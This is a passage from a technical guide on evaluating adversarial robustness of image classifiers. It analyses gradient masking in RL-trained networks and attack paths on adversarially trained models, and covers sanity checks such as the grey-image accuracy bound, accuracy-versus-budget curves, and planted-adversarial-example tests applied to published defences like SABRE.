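An attack path is easier to interpret when it can be compared with paths from other models. Two studies ran the same attack on several models and recorded what happened at each step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with reinforcement learning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Dhairysheel Durgule, 2026) compares an ordinary model with two adversarially trained ones.

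### Training a classifier with rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding good choices. In the version Zou and colleagues used, the network picks a label for each training image and gets a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. Half the time it samples the label from its own output probabilities, and otherwise it picks one at random. The network changes only when the reward is 1, and the change makes the chosen label more likely in future.

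This method resembles ordinary cross-entropy training. If the network gives the correct label a probability of $p$, it picks that label with probability $0.5p + 0.05$ on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the update is then the same as in cross-entropy training. The average update for an image is therefore the ordinary one multiplied by $0.5p + 0.05$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1. RL adds noise and gives less weight to images whose correct label has a low predicted probability. It also took 2,000 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for ordinary training. Zou and colleagues report no ordinary network trained for 2,000 passes, so some of the differences below may come from longer training.

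They trained a six-layer network in four ways and attacked each version with 250 steps of PGD, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0. Each step follows the full gradient rather than only its sign, rescaled to a fixed length of 0.3. They also ran AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy from the PGD test.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, first attack only | AutoAttack, all four attacks |
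|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.74% | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% |
| Adversarial | 90.11% | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% |
| RL | 88.50% | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% |
| RL and adversarial | 87.63% | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% |

The RL network leads the ordinary one by 51 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack the lead shrinks to 1.3 points and then to 0.4. The last column probably shows the images that survived all four of AutoAttack's attacks, because Croce and colleagues explain that it runs each attack only on images that survived the previous ones. Zou and colleagues instead treat the column as the result of Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

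The two tests also seem to use different budgets. Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. The ordinary network did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, which would be strange if both attacks had the same budget. AutoAttack's scores are much closer to those from a separate test with plain sign-based PGD at 8/255, which left the ordinary network with 13.35% and the RL network with 15.76%. AutoAttack's refinements may therefore have had little to do with the RL network's collapse, since plain PGD was enough to cause it once it used the sign of the gradient.

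### The attack path on the RL network

To see why PGD struggled, Zou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps:

$$\cos_t = \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}.$$

A value of 1 means the gradient kept its direction, 0 means it turned by a right angle, and −1 means it reversed. On the ordinary network, the similarity stayed near 0.8, a turn of about 37 degrees per step. On the RL network, it fell to about −0.2, a turn of more than 100 degrees. The gradient's length was about 0.6 on the ordinary network and 0.1 on the RL network.

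A step of length 0.3 changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.4 levels per colour value. A turn of more than 90 degrees over such a small change suggests a spiky loss surface.

The turning also wastes most of the attack's effort. Suppose, as a simplification, that gradients $k$ steps apart have a similarity of $\rho^k$. Without projection, $n$ steps of length $\ell$ then carry the image a distance of roughly

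$$\ell\sqrt{n\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

With 250 steps of 0.3, a similarity of 0.8 gives a distance of about 14, so the attack easily reaches its limit of 7.0. A similarity of −0.2 gives about 3.9, so the attack would end just over halfway to the limit.

The short gradients are harder to interpret. They mean that the loss rises slowly, which could happen because the model is robust or because it is very confident. They don't shorten the steps, because the attack rescales every gradient to the same length. Before the attack, the average gradient length over the whole dataset was almost the same for the two networks (2.16 for ordinary training and 1.95 for RL). These averages may come mostly from a few images with very large gradients.

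Zou and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the loss can rise after $\tau$ steps of length $\alpha$:

$$J(x_\tau) \le J(x_0) + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\|g_t\| + \frac{L\alpha^2\tau}{2},$$

where $J$ is the loss and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound applies only to images on the attack path, so it is compatible with any number of adversarial examples elsewhere in the budget. It is also too loose to explain why the attack failed. With gradients of length 0.1 over 250 steps, the middle term alone is 7.5, while a cross-entropy above 2.3 already guarantees a wrong label when there are ten classes.

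An attack path that steps back and forth, with small gradients that keep reversing, can mean either that the gradients are masked or that the attack has found a true peak of the loss inside the budget. The two cases differ in whether the budget contains adversarial examples that the attack missed.

### Images attacked on other networks

Zou and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between networks. They attacked images on each of the four networks, then tested all four on every set of attacked images. In the table below, each row is the network being tested, and each column is the network used to make the images.

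| Network under test | Made on ordinary | Made on adversarial | Made on RL | Made on RL and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.81% | 7.18% | 48.45% | 43.15% |
| Adversarial | 9.53% | 5.74% | 50.14% | 44.86% |
| RL | 8.29% | 7.92% | 48.84% | 42.69% |
| RL and adversarial | 30.88% | 22.56% | 54.31% | 46.91% |

Direct attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones, and they do for the two networks trained without RL. But the RL network kept 48.84% accuracy on images made to fool it and only 8.29% on images made to fool the ordinary network. Adversarial examples for the RL network are plentiful, but PGD fails to find them by following the network's own gradients. Together with the reversing gradients, this is strong evidence of gradient masking.

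The third column shows that the RL network's gradients were of little use to PGD. All four networks score between 48% and 54% on images made on the RL network, and the RL network does no worse than the ordinary one. If the attack had found real weaknesses of the RL network, that network's score should have dropped most. These perturbations behave more like noise that damages every network about equally.

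Zou and colleagues acknowledge that RL disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them, which is close to a definition of masking. They still see a practical benefit because many evaluators and attackers use PGD by default. The benefit seems small, because an attacker could train an ordinary network on one GPU in about 20 minutes, compared with about 300 for RL training, and use it to cut the RL network's accuracy to 8%.

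The RL network is deterministic and contains only standard layers, so it meets all three of RobustBench's conditions for entry. An evaluator would see no warning signs in its design.

### What a robust model should score at this budget

If an attack spreads its changes evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0 allows

$$\frac{7.0}{\sqrt{3072}} \times 255 \approx 32$$

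levels per value. RobustBench's standard $\ell_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, or about 2.3 levels. Zou and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with an average change of 32 levels unless the attack used only part of its budget. On their larger images, with 224 by 224 pixels, the same 7.0 comes to fewer than five levels per value.

At 32 levels, the correct label is in doubt for some images. The attack could turn any photograph whose colour values have a standard deviation below 32 levels into plain grey. More generally, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, point out that if two images from different classes lie within twice the budget of each other, an attack can change both into the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly. With a budget of 7.0, this applies to any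 such pair less than 14 apart. In their experiments on just two CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training stopped converging once the budget exceeded 1.5.

Published results suggest that today's robust models should score close to zero at a budget of 7.0. MadryLab, a research group that releases trained networks, lists $\ell_2$ results for four CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary network kept 8.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.25 and 0% at 1.0. The best robust network kept 52.72% at 1.0 and 18.59% at 2.0. A score of 56% at 7.0 is therefore reason enough to doubt that a model's robustness is genuine.

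Zou and colleagues' own numbers confirm that it is far too high. If every colour value changes by at most 16/255, the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation is at most $16/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3.48$. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.5, and certainly one with a budget of 7.0, can therefore reach every image that an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 can. The table pairs each $\ell_\infty$ budget with an $\ell_2$ budget slightly larger than the maximum $\ell_2$ size it allows, and gives the RL network's accuracy under PGD.

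| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Largest possible $\ell_2$ size | Accuracy | $\ell_2$ budget that contains it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 71.88% | 0.5 | 71.17% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.28% | 1.0 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.76% | 2.0 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

In the last three rows, the attack with more freedom did much worse. The $\ell_\infty$ attack found images that the $\ell_2$ budget also allows, so, assuming both tests used the same network, its robust accuracy at 7.0 is at most 4.18%, not 55.77%. The RL network therefore has no special protection under either budget, although Zou and colleagues take the low $\ell_\infty$ scores as a sign that RL protects against one kind of attack and not another.

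The $\ell_2$ attack was weak on ordinary networks too. At 3.5 it left the ordinary six-layer network with 14.26% accuracy, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 16/255 left only 0.29%. At 7.0, an ordinary ResNet-18 still had 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained one had 67.61%, more than the six-layer RL network. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother features in deeper networks. A failing attack is a better explanation, because MadryLab's ordinary network is deeper still and had no accuracy left at 1.0. The ResNets had fitted more than 99.9% of their training images, so their logits may have been widely separated, which Croce and Hein found can make cross-entropy gradients vanish. The attack also came from CleverHans, one of the libraries with the silent-success fault described above. That fault would matter most on a path that keeps reversing.

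This complicates the comparison between RL and ordinary training. The attack performed poorly on every network, and RL made it perform much worse on the six-layer one.

### RL combined with adversarial training

Zou and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, so that RL makes gradients less useful and adversarial training moves the decision boundaries away. At the large $\ell_2$ budget, the combined network clearly masks its gradients. Its accuracy was 46.91% under direct attack but 22.56% on images made on the adversarially trained network. On the images made to fool it, it also scored higher than any of the other three networks did. By the same argument as above, its 8.49% accuracy at 16/255 means its robust accuracy at 7.0 can't exceed 8.49%, though the reported figure is 48.63%.

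Whether it is more robust at smaller budgets is harder to settle. Under the full AutoAttack it kept 32.41%, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Some of that lead may be real, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. But Square Attack removed three points that the gradient attacks had missed. Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack warn users of any such drop larger than 0.2 points, after they found a model on which rerunning Square Attack 30 times lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The drop exceeds 0.2 points for all four networks here, including the ordinary one, so the problem isn't specific to RL, but none of the four scores is safe to treat as final.

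The training method is another reason for doubt, because both adversarially trained networks learned from one-step attacks with a budget of 3/255. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, warns that weak adversarial training can make a network's gradient point the wrong way near each image while changing nothing further out. Since RL training lasted 20 times as long, the combined network was also trained on about 20 times as many attacked images as the other.

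The lead is much smaller on other datasets. After all four attacks, the combined network led by 15.14% to 13.95% on CIFAR-100 and by 8.94% to 8.08% on a hundred-class version of ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. Transferring images from the adversarially trained network at 8/255 and running Square Attack with more restarts would each test the CIFAR-10 result with little compute. Even if all of the 32.41% is real, it is well below the 53% that MadryLab's adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept under PGD at 8/255.

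### Three models of clothing images

The RL experiment compares paths on a model that masks its gradients and one that is simply fragile. Durgule's study adds adversarially trained models. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 and 51 grey levels. Durgule measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD, counting an image as correct only if the model still classified it correctly after attacks from each of three random starts.

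| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

To trace the attack paths, Durgule recorded all 20 steps from a single random start for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The published curves are for a budget of 0.1.

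The ordinary model's loss rose sharply, while the losses of the two adversarially trained models rose slowly and levelled off at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this small gap with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a model is. This result, mentioned earlier, depends on comparing different attack budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two models' robust accuracy is also similar, at 73% and 75%.

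A fair test would use the paths at 0.2, which Durgule recorded but did not plot. The loss curves would almost certainly separate there. When a model mislabels an image, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. At 0.2, the model trained at 0.1 fails on about 90% of the images it first got right, so its average loss is at least 0.6 and probably far higher.

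The result for gradient direction is better supported. At the first step, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, though the second figure rose later in the attack. Both models were measured at 0.1, where their robust accuracy is nearly the same, so models with similar robust accuracy can differ greatly in gradient similarity.

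Durgule found that steps to failure, the number of steps before the label first becomes wrong, separated the models most clearly. The ordinary model usually failed at the first step. Failures of the model adversarially trained at 0.1 were spread over the attack, while many images survived to the end on the one adversarially trained at 0.2. The study gives no counts, but the accuracies imply that about 85% of initially correct images survive on the 0.1 model and 89% on the 0.2 model, so both histograms should have a large peak at the end. The measure clearly separates ordinary from adversarial training, as robust accuracy already does, but it can't separate the two robust models by much at this budget.

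None of the three models was known to mask its gradients, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the study can't show which measurements detect masking. The model trained at 0.2 is worth testing for masking because its gradients start out poorly aligned and its accuracy falls by only seven points when the budget doubles. The RL network's accuracy also fell slowly as its $\ell_2$ budget grew, because the attack could not use the larger budget.

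### What the path adds to robust accuracy

Gradient similarity helps show whether the attack could follow the loss surface. A low value is a reason to try smaller steps or average gradients over noisy copies of the image, and a fall in accuracy then reveals masking. No single threshold fits every test, because similarity depends on step size, and on any smooth surface a short enough step leaves the gradient almost unchanged. Durgule's steps moved pixels by up to six levels, while those on the RL network moved colour values by only about 1.4 levels on average, so the RL network's −0.2 is more alarming than its difference from 0.198 suggests.

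Loss curves show whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped, which is one of the six signs of failure covered above. A curve of average loss is a poor substitute for robust accuracy because it can hide how the loss is spread across images. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 45% to the correct class and 50% to a wrong class on every image. Its average loss is about 0.8 and its robust accuracy is zero. Another model with a loss of 0.05 on 80% of images and 3.8 on the rest has the same average loss but a robust accuracy of 80%. Plotting the individual curves, or at least their spread, avoids this problem.

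Steps to failure are most closely tied to robust accuracy, because the robust accuracy for a run is the share of images that never fail multiplied by clean accuracy. They also show when the failures happen. If labels are still changing in the last few steps, a longer attack will probably break more images. If failures stopped long before the end, more steps of the same attack are unlikely to help, but a different attack still might. About 63% of the images that the RL network initially labelled correctly survived all 250 steps of PGD at 7.0, although the $\ell_\infty$ results imply that fewer than 5% of them are robust at that budget.

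## Tests whose correct result is known in advance

Nobody normally knows a model's true robust accuracy, so an evaluator can't check an attack's result against it. In a few situations, though, the evaluator can deduce in advance what a working attack must achieve. An attack that achieves less has failed, whatever the model.

### Five symptoms of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. In each case, an attack does worse than it would if its gradients were useful.

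One sign that robustness may not be genuine is that a one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack should do at least as well, because it can reach any point a single step can and can also change direction along the way. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss close to the original image, which a single large step jumps over.

Black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradients, should not beat white-box attacks, which have full access to the model, because a white-box attacker could always run the black-box attack. The RL network failed this test. Images made by attacking an ordinary network fooled it far more often than images made by attacking the RL network itself.

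Average success rates can hide a gradient attack's failures on individual images. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and a gradient-free attack fools it on images 31 to 80. The gradient attack has the higher success rate, as it should, but it missed 20 images that the other attack broke. Counting both attacks, robust accuracy is 20%, not the 40% measured with the gradient attack alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for evaluators, recommends comparing attacks image by image and looking for what the missed images have in common.

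Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack such as PGD finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. This is a very weak attack, even on a linear classifier. If all 3,072 weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier have the same size $w$, the worst perturbation changes the score by $3072\,w\varepsilon$. Random changes of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total effect is only $\sqrt{3072}\,w\varepsilon$, or about $55\,w\varepsilon$. The best of 100,000 tries is typically about 4.4 standard deviations out, which is 8% of the worst case. An evaluator therefore learns almost nothing when random sampling fails, but a success where PGD failed means that something is badly wrong with the PGD attack.

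Another symptom is that the attack does no better with a larger perturbation budget. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the attack could at least return the same images it found with the smaller one.

The remaining symptom is an unlimited attack that fails on some images. An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Pintor and colleagues' unconstrained-failure indicator is based on this rule.

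### The grey-image argument

An attack doesn't need an unlimited budget before its correct result is known. Put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and consider a plain grey image $g$, with every value at 0.5. No pixel value can be more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale, so for every image $x$,

$$\|x - g\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5.$$

With a budget of 0.5, an attack can therefore turn every test image into $g$. The model has to give $g$ a single label, and that label is wrong for every image from any other class. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the test images, then

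$$\text{robust accuracy at } 0.5 \;\le\; \max_k \pi_k.$$

If every input is replaced by the same grey image, a model's accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%, whatever its architecture or training method. An evaluator can confirm this by running the model once on that image.

The accuracy ceiling at a budget of 0.5 depends on the mix of classes. If 83% of the test images belonged to one class, a model could legitimately score 83% by giving grey that label. At a budget of 1, the attack can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must be zero whatever the mix, unless the model gives every possible image the same label.

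An attack can turn a low-contrast image grey with a smaller budget. A photograph whose values all lie between 0.2 and 0.7 needs only 0.3, while handwritten digits on a black background need the full 0.5.

### Curves of accuracy against budget

A curve that shows accuracy at many budgets lets an evaluator check several of these rules at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it through the size $d_i$ of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong on image $i$:

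$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\,[d_i > \varepsilon],$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 3, 6, 10 and 40 levels, where 0 means that the model is wrong before any attack. Accuracy is then 80% with no attack, 40% at a budget of eight levels and 0% at 40.

An attack can only overestimate these distances. If it needs 12 levels to fool the model on the image whose true distance is 6, the measured accuracy at 8 levels is 60% instead of 40%. The measured accuracy curve therefore lies on or above the true one.

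The true curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises. For CIFAR-10, a working attack should produce roughly the following.

| Budget | Accuracy | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean accuracy | The originals |
| 8/255 | From 0% to about 74%, the best score so far | Look like the originals |
| 51/255 | Near chance or below | Noise can make most of them unrecognisable |
| 128/255 | At most 10% | Can all be plain grey |
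| 255/255 | 0% | Can be any picture, including one of another class |

Accuracy at intermediate perturbation budgets depends on the dataset. People can often still read handwritten MNIST digits after pixel changes of 0.3, or 77 levels, and adversarially trained models keep more than 90% accuracy at that budget. In general, the perturbation should become more visible as the budget grows. If the images stop changing, the attack is no longer using its full budget.

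PGD needs a separate run for each budget, while a minimum-norm attack searches directly for the smallest perturbation and gives the whole curve in one run. However, a curve built from a list of distances can never rise, so it cannot show one of the five symptoms. A clear rise in a PGD curve proves that the attack failed.

Curves also show how much a ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. When they varied the $\ell_\infty$ budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two. Their curves combine many attacks and use the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. This gives a tighter estimate, but it is still too high wherever all the attacks fail.

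### Ballots that an attack could not change

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained six models without any defence on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images. None of the models is used in real voting machines. One training set contained only clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, and the other added borderline marks.

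The table shows accuracy for one architecture, ResNet-20, on equal numbers of filled and blank bubbles, all of which it classified correctly before the attack. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size.

| Training set | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | One-step | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
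| With borderline marks | PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| With borderline marks | APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | APGD, logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | One-step | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
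| Clear marks only | APGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | APGD, logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

On the model trained with borderline marks, PGD left 16.6% accuracy even at 255/255, a budget large enough to turn any bubble into any other. MIM, a version of PGD with momentum, gave the same figures. The grey-image ceiling would have missed this failure, because it is 50% with two equally common classes. The failure is visible from the flat line and from the ceiling of zero at the full pixel range. With APGD using cross-entropy, accuracy even rose as the budget grew, from 16.8% to more than 64%. On another architecture, VGG-16, accuracy was zero at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255.

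The cause was rounding. The published defence whose widely separated logits Croce and Hein rescaled had the same problem, but here it came from ordinary training on an easy task. For one filled bubble the logits were 49.218 and −48.582, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $10^{-38}$, and the computation returned zero, so the cross-entropy gradient was zero too. A similar-looking bubble had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-16}$. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, this nonzero value is enough for it to work.

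Mahmood and colleagues counted the zero gradients in a separate run on 1,000 bubbles. On the model trained with borderline marks, 179 bubbles (17.9%) had a zero gradient at the first step. This is close to the 16.6% that survived PGD at every budget, so the attack probably never changed most of the images that survived it. On the model trained only on clear marks, all 1,000 gradients were zero.

Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, and the curves then fell as they should. The failure was also visible in the attacked images, which showed no extra noise with cross-entropy as the budget grew. With the logit difference, the noise became noticeable at 16/255 and obvious at 32/255.

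The one-step results on the model trained only on clear marks are hard to explain. They nearly match those of the repaired attack, although a zero gradient should have stopped a one-step attack as well. The programs may have computed the gradient differently.

A failed check shows that the attack is faulty, but the model may still be robust. PGD was plainly broken on the same model, yet the repaired attack left 100% accuracy at 8/255, the same figure the broken attack happened to give.

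### A published defence with impossible figures

A reader can sometimes apply these checks without running any code. SABRE is a defence that filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the main computer security conferences, accepted it in 2024. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that an accuracy curve in the SABRE paper was impossible. The curve showed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same grey and so limits accuracy to 10%.

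Two other results in the paper suggested that the evaluation was faulty. In a test on spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. The defence's designers replied that their filter removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini observed that the attacker would then do better to leave the input alone. An attack weaker than doing nothing can't measure robustness. The paper also reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, when the known figure is above 90%, which made SABRE's improvement look much larger.

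*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), a technical note, gives the explanation. SABRE's filter was differentiable, but the evaluation code wrapped it in BPDA, which replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. After a one-line change removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell below 5% with seven attack steps and to zero with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 also fell to zero.

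The designers then changed the code three times, and Carlini broke each version:

- The second version rounded pixel values with a supposedly differentiable function whose slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. This time the attack needed BPDA.
- The third version reduced the filter's input to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero. PGD left 90% accuracy, and ignoring the rounding during the attack reduced that to zero.
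- The fourth version reached 100% accuracy under PGD, higher than without an attack. Reversing the direction of PGD's steps brought it down to 4%.

Carlini also gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, the evaluation checklist and screenshots of the SABRE paper. GPT-4 identified the impossible accuracy at 0.5 (which it read off the graph as about 93%) and the rise in accuracy under attack. This kind of review is now cheap enough that a conference could run it on every submission.

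The same conference accepted a similar paper in 2023. Its curve showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time at a budget of 2.5, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

### Planting an adversarial example

Impossible curves reveal gross errors, but the results known in advance are for budgets far above 8/255. An attack could reduce accuracy to zero at 255/255 and still miss most adversarial examples at 8/255. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with a known result at the budget being evaluated. It alters the defended model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then checks whether the original attack finds it.

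For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points around the image. Some lie well inside the budget and others lie exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all the points through the defended network, stopping before its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that labels the image and the inner points 0 and the points at the limit 1. It has to classify all of them correctly, or the test skips this image.
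4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the original model's. Otherwise the test could remove a saturation problem that the attack has to cope with.
5. Run the original attack on the altered model, starting from the image. Every point at the limit is now a valid adversarial example, so a working attack should find one.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack had steps, to see how hard the task is.

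The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The random trials check whether the test is too easy. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, a high score is only weak evidence that the attack works.

An evaluator can adjust the difficulty of the test. Suppose the features reduce to one number, which is at most 0.3 for the inner points and 0.5 for the point at the limit. A new layer that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.31 gives the attack a large region to find, and moving the switch to 0.49 shrinks that region. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They varied the difficulty for three attacks on one defence. The original PGD attack had left the defence with 32.32% robust accuracy, APGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test got harder, the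 scores of PGD and APGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the test correctly identified the strongest attack on the real model.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For one of the other two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the evaluation scored 0.04, meaning that the attack missed a planted adversarial example 96% of the time. Because of a coding error, the network's normalisation layers kept updating their statistics, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing these layers and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

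The other defence uses a detector to reject suspicious images, but its evaluators had attacked only the classifier. For such defences, the test has two versions: the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts in one, and a planted example that it rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The evaluators' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack designed for both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

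Later, Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the multi-resolution model's original evaluation, which found the planted example only 60% of the time.

The test caught 11 of the 13 original evaluations, all of which were flawed. That is a good detection rate, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because the sample contains no sound evaluation of a robust model. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A failed test means that a better attack may exist, but the measured accuracy may still be useful.

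### Why passing is not proof

The two flawed evaluations that passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test show how it can miss errors. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had aimed it away from the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. On images the model had misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because its altered model never misclassifies the starting image. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

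Even a well-tuned test measures the attack's success on a different model from the one being evaluated. The new last layer separates random points at different distances from one image, whereas the original separates cats from dogs. An attack may follow the gradient easily on the new task but get stuck on the original one.

Another limitation of comparing attacks is that it reveals a failure only if some other attack does better. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that randomness in a model can defeat gradient-free attacks as well as gradient attacks. A black-box attack then does no better than PGD, so the comparison does not reveal the failure.

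In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained MNIST classifiers with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training image by clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them. In three of these models, PGD's success rate stopped rising as the budget or the number of steps grew, which suggests masking. The three models still passed another check, because an unlimited gradient attack designed to find small perturbations succeeded on every image.

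That attack also produced the wrong robustness ranking. It needed $\ell_2$ perturbations of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool the private models on every image, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary network of the same design, so the private models looked more robust. But a gradient-free attack limited to a distance of 1 fooled the private models on 81% to 95% of images and the ordinary one on only 19%. Some of the images the unlimited attack produced for one private model were entirely black. Boenisch and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had recorded only the attack's 100% success rate.

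Defence papers sometimes treat such checks as proof. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that its models' accuracy falls to zero at large budgets and that their loss under one-step attacks rises linearly with the budget. It takes both results as evidence that there is no gradient masking. These are good signs, and the paper supports them with AutoAttack and other tests, but neither result rules out a missed adversarial example on a particular image.

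A model can show none of the five symptoms even when an attack badly overestimates its robustness. Suppose that at 8/255 a model keeps 88% accuracy under random noise, 70% under a black-box attack, 60% under a one-step attack and 45% under PGD, and that its accuracy under PGD falls steadily to zero as the perturbation size grows. These results are in the right order, but if the true robust accuracy at 8/255 is 10%, PGD has missed adversarial examples for 35 of every 100 images.

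## A defence with recognisable perturbations that stronger attacks broke

Evaluations of the multi-resolution model first overestimated its robustness, then underestimated it. AutoAttack was too weak against the model, so the model ranked near the top of the leaderboard. Three months later, a stronger attack reduced its accuracy almost to zero, but that attack exceeded the perturbation budget. The corrected accuracy figures lie between the two results, much closer to the lower one.

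### Noisy copies and layer predictions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled their defence on human sight. The eye constantly makes small, involuntary movements, so the brain judges a stream of slightly different views. Their classifier similarly receives several versions of each image. It shrinks a 32×32 image to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges the small versions to full size and stacks them with the original, which gives the network 12 colour channels instead of three. It also randomly shifts each copy by up to three pixels, makes small random changes to its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. In training, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 51 levels, which is more than six times the usual attack budget of eight.

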